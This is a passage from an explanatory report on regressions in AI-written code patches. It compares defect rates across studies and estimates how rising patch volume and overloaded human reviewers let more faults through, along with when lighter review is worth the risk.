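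Internal documents complicate the denial. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that a document prepared for a meeting about the incidents listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting. In the documents, Amazon also promised "controlled friction" for changes to critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that these measures were temporary and covered about 335 systems.

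Extra checks on critical systems are therefore better documented than a sign-off rule for AI work. Amazon disputes that AI-written code caused any of the outages, so the case is weak evidence about AI patches. Amazon also said its systems had let one team's mistake do more damage than it should have, the problem that staged rollout addresses.

### Staged rollout and reversal

In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a small share of its users or servers, watches for errors and then expands the release. Paraspatki and colleagues describe Meta doing this with "canary" tests. Developers at Meta can also clear the warning on a high-risk change without an extra reviewer if they add a plan for reversing the change safely, such as a switch that turns it off.

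Releasing a change to a small share of users first works well for catching regressions that are frequent and obvious. If a change breaks the checkout for everyone, releasing it to 1% of users reveals the fault while sparing the other 99%. Rare faults are much easier to miss. If a regression affects one in 10,000 users, a trial on 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including anyone affected.

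Security holes are harder still, since they can go unnoticed for much longer than a rollout lasts.

How quickly a change can be reversed also depends on who controls the software. A company can switch off a change on its own servers within minutes, but open-source maintainers can only publish another version and wait for people to install it. Reversing a security fix, as some companies did with Microsoft's October update, also brings back the original vulnerability.

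## Estimating how many regressions escape

No study has followed AI patches from submission to release and counted the regressions that got through, so an estimate has to combine figures from several studies. Many of those figures measure different things.

| Study | Who wrote the patches | Task | Before or after review | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | People | Security fixes, mostly small | After | New error | About 5% |
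| Xiao and colleagues | People | Linux regressions | After | Another reported regression | 3.9% |
| Yin and colleagues | People | Bugs in released operating systems | After | Any bad fix that affected users | 14.8% to 24.4% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | People | Changes of all kinds | After | Fix needed within 30 days | 2.34% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Agents | Changes of all kinds | After | Fix needed within 30 days | 3.68% |
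| Wang and colleagues | AI systems from around 2024 and 2025 | Ordinary Python bugs | Before, but after a benchmark's tests | Failure in the project's other tests | 7.8% |
| Team Atlanta | Agents from early 2026 | Planted security holes | Before, but after automatic checks | Regression | 7.6% to 15.2% |
| 1Password | Two models from mid-2026 | Six complex security holes | Before | Regression | 24.6% |
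| 1Password | Two models from mid-2026 | Six complex security holes | Before | Old hole left open, new one opened, or both | 53.9% |

1Password's rate for AI patches (24.6%) is about five times Li and Paxson's rate for human patches (5%), but the difference can't be attributed to AI alone, because only the human patches had been through review and 1Password chose unusually hard repairs. The two rates from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues can be compared with each other, but not with the 5%, which covers only security fixes and includes faults that took longer than 30 days to appear.

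The catch rate should be combined only with the pre-review rates. It is the weakest input because nobody has measured it in real projects. The calculations below mostly assume 50%, the share of planted faults that developers found in one experiment, though most of those faults weren't regressions.

### A thousand merged security fixes

If people write 1,000 security fixes and projects merge them, Li and Paxson's rate gives

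**1,000 × 5% = 50 regressions**

The true number is probably higher, because the 5% is a lower bound.

No comparable count exists for merged AI security fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of a follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes. Applying that ratio to a 5% baseline gives a rough estimate of about 79 regressions per 1,000 fixes, with a range of 55 to 112 based on the study's confidence interval. This assumes that the ratio, measured across all kinds of changes made by agents from the first half of 2025, also holds for regressions in security fixes.

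### Three times as many patches

Now suppose that a project receives 1,000 patches, 10% of them would cause a regression, and reviewers catch half of those. The number of submissions then triples, while the patches stay exactly as good as before:

```text
At first:                     1,000 × 10% × 50%   =  50 escapes
Three times the patches:      3,000 × 10% × 50%   = 150 escapes
Catch rate raised to 83.3%:   3,000 × 10% × 16.7% =  50 escapes
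```

To keep escapes at 50, reviewers have to cut the share of faulty patches they miss by two thirds, from 50% to 16.7%. A project that started by catching 20% of faulty patches would need to catch 73%, and one that started at 80% would need to catch 93%.

This is hard because the reviewers have to stop five times as many faulty patches as before (250 instead of 50) while reading three times as many patches overall.

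AI reviewers might supply much of the improvement. Yang and colleagues calculated 82.1% for people and the best AI reviewer together, which is close to the 83.3% needed here. The figure would probably be lower for bug fixes alone.

### When half of the patches are defective

If review stops half of the 53.9% of 1Password's patches that left or opened a security hole, and accepts everything else, the share of merged patches that are still defective is

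**(53.9% × 0.5) / (100% − 53.9% × 0.5) = 37%**

It would be easy to misread this as a 37% regression rate. The breakdown for 2,000 submitted patches looks like this (rounding leaves two of them out):

| Outcome | Submitted | Merged if review stops half of the 53.9% | Merged if review stops half of all faulty patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fix | 520 | 520 | 520 |
| Hole closed, other behaviour wrongly changed | 402 | 402 | 201 |
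| Hole still open, no new one | 986 | 493 | 493 |
| New hole opened | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 1,998 | 1,460 | 1,259 |

Of the 538 defective patches behind the 37%, 493 are failed fixes that leave users no worse off, except that they may think they are safe. Only the other 45 introduced a new vulnerability. The 53.9% also leaves out patches that fixed the vulnerability but broke something else, so the calculation assumes all 402 of those pass review. When they are counted, 31% of the merged patches contain a regression. If reviewers stop half of every kind of faulty patch, as in the last column, the share falls to 20%.

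Both shares are far above the human 5%. How good would review have to be to bring AI patches down to that level? The answer depends heavily on which patches reviewers receive:

| Patches | Faulty in any way | Regressive | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, best combinations | 20% | 7.6% | 39% |
| Team Atlanta, weakest combinations | 40% | 15.2% | 77% |
| 1Password | 74% | 24.6% | 94% |

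These catch rates assume that reviewers accept every sound patch and are equally good at spotting each kind of fault. A catch rate of 39% looks achievable, though Team Atlanta's patches had already passed automatic checks, so the remaining faults may be hard to see. A catch rate of 94% is higher than the slow, formal inspections of the 1970s achieved. With ordinary review, good agents whose patches go through thorough automatic checks could therefore come close to the human rate. Ordinary review seems unable to achieve this for complex repairs that nobody has tested properly.

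### Which input matters most

The number of regressions that escape review is proportional to both the number of patches and the defect rate, so doubling either one doubles the escapes. The proportional effect of raising the catch rate depends on where it starts. With 100 faulty patches, each extra 10 percentage points stops 10 more of them. Going from 80% to 90% therefore halves the escapes, from 20 to 10, but going from 10% to 20% reduces them by only a ninth, from 90 to 80.

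Which input matters most in practice depends on how much each one varies. For a realistic change in volume, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The table starts from the same example as before (1,000 patches, a 10% defect rate and a 50% catch rate) and changes one input at a time:

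| Input | Range | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patches | 1,000 to 3,100 | 50 to 155 |
| Defect rate | 7.6% to 24.6% | 38 to 123 |
| Catch rate | 80% to 20% | 20 to 80 |

The defect rates are the lowest and highest regression rates that the last two studies in the comparison table found in AI patches before human review. The 80% comes from the formal inspections, and the 20% is an invented figure for hasty review. Each input changes the result by a factor of three or four, so none clearly matters most.

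Some company data suggest that incidents have risen recently mostly because there are more pull requests. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), which uses 12 months of records from 22,000 developers, reports that monthly incidents rose by 125.4% but incidents per pull request rose by only 14.5%. If the two figures cover the same teams, the number of pull requests must have roughly doubled (2.254 / 1.145 = 1.97), which accounts for most of the extra incidents.

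In the company's April dataset, however, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, so the risk of each change mattered a great deal. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026 The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) adds that median review time grew fivefold and that 31% more pull requests were merged without any review. Faros sells software for monitoring engineering teams, and its figures don't separate incidents caused by AI code from others.

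### When reviewers can't keep up

The estimate so far is based on a catch rate that stays the same however many patches arrive. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

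The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for careful review and to have approved the rest with little scrutiny.

Open-source reviewers also comment less than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured human comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traceable AI use and to 46% for others. The share of pull requests that people reviewed stayed at about 80% for those without traceable AI use, but fell below 30% for those from accounts that submit large numbers of pull requests automatically.

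Fewer comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers miss more faults. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) provides some evidence that overloaded reviewers miss more. It compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that had caught a security defect with 374 that had missed one. Reviews that took longer were more likely to catch the defect, while developers who had done more reviews were less likely to. The researchers recommend sharing reviews more evenly to avoid fatigue. But a developer's total number of reviews is only a rough guide to how busy they were on a given day.

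To see what a fixed amount of attention does to the estimate, suppose that reviewers can read 1,000 patches carefully and catch 50% of the regressions in them. They skim any further patches and catch 10%. As before, 10% of all patches would cause a regression:

| Patches | Read carefully | Escapes at a constant 50% | Escapes with skimming | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
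| 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 140 | 30% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 150 | 230 | 23% |
| 3,100 | 1,500 | 155 | 219 | 29% |

When the number of patches triples, 4.6 times as many regressions escape, even though the patches are no worse and the reviewers are no less skilled. The last row uses the growth in patches and reviewers from the company's data. Having 50% more reviewers helps, but the number of escaped regressions still more than quadruples.

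In that last example, the share of merged patches with a regression would rise from 5.3% to 7.3%. He and colleagues found no such rise at the real company. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI reviewers may have made up for the missing human attention, since they went from reviewing about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The patches may also have improved. But the researchers warn that both measures are coarse and miss some defects, and that reverts look rarer when the number of pull requests is growing fast.

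The number of reverts can also grow while the rate stays steady. By April 2026, developers using AI were opening an estimated 1.4 times as many reverts as they would have without it, because they were opening 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

### What waiting costs

Projects could let patches wait instead of skimming them, but that would delay working fixes, whose benefits aren't included in the count of escaped regressions. At Li and Paxson's rates, merging 1,000 human security fixes completely closes about 930 holes and causes about 50 regressions, or roughly 19 closed holes per regression. Merging 1,000 of 1Password's AI patches without review would close about 484 holes and cause about 246 regressions, or roughly two closed holes per regression.

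These ratios aren't enough to decide whether to merge, because an open hole and a regression can do very different amounts of harm. A hole that only the maintainers know about may be harmless for months, but attackers can use it once it is public. Li and Paxson found that 21.2% of the vulnerabilities they studied became public before a fix existed, and about a quarter of those were still unfixed 30 days later. However, Microsoft's figures for 2026 suggest that attackers are known to use only a small share of the holes they could.

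Waiting for a review also doesn't help if none comes. *Learning From Developers* (2026) examined 1,633 patches proposed for the Linux kernel and found that 53.2% received no review and that a few experts did much of the reviewing. Spreading reviews more evenly can shorten the wait. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) cites a Microsoft system that factored in each candidate's open reviews when suggesting reviewers and improved review times by 14% to 21%, depending on the project.

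Merging a patch now with lighter review does less harm than waiting for a full review if

**chance the patch works × days of waiting avoided × daily harm from the bug**

is greater than

**extra risk of a regression × days the regression would last × daily harm from the regression**

The extra risk of light review is the defect rate multiplied by the difference between the two catch rates. If 10% of patches would cause a regression, and full review catches 50% of those but light review catches only 10%, the extra risk is 10% × 40%, or 4%.

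Dividing the known parts of the first product by those of the second gives a break-even point. It is the number of times worse, per day, the regression would have to be than the original bug before waiting became the better choice. The table compares several cases:

| Case | Chance the patch works | Days of waiting avoided | Extra risk | Days the regression lasts | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
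| Four-week queue | 90% | 28 | 4% | 33 | 19 times |
| Two-day queue | 90% | 2 | 4% | 33 | 1.4 times |
| AI patch for a complex hole | 48% | 28 | 10% | 33 | 4 times |
| Regression is a hidden security hole | 90% | 28 | 4% | 438 | 1.4 times |
| Regression can be reversed in a day | 90% | 28 | 4% | 1 | 630 times |

The 33 days is Li and Paxson's median time between a regressive security fix and its follow-up. The 438 days also comes from their data. In half of the projects they studied, the typical vulnerability had been in the code for longer than that before it was fixed. The third case uses 1Password's rates, and the other chances and risks are invented.

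A four-week queue therefore justifies lighter review of a fix for a security hole that attackers are already using, unless the patch could break something much more important. A fix for an old bug that an AI tool has just found and no user has ever noticed can wait for full review, because the bug's daily harm is close to zero and almost any regression would be more than 19 times worse. Many of the AI-assisted fixes now reaching the Linux kernel may be of this kind.

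For urgent fixes, the break-even point rises sharply if the project can undo a mistake quickly. A company that can switch off a change on its own servers can reasonably merge with lighter review, as long as it would notice the regression within a day. A missing ownership check like the one in `show_report` could go unnoticed for a year, so changes to access-control code need a full review even when the queue is long.
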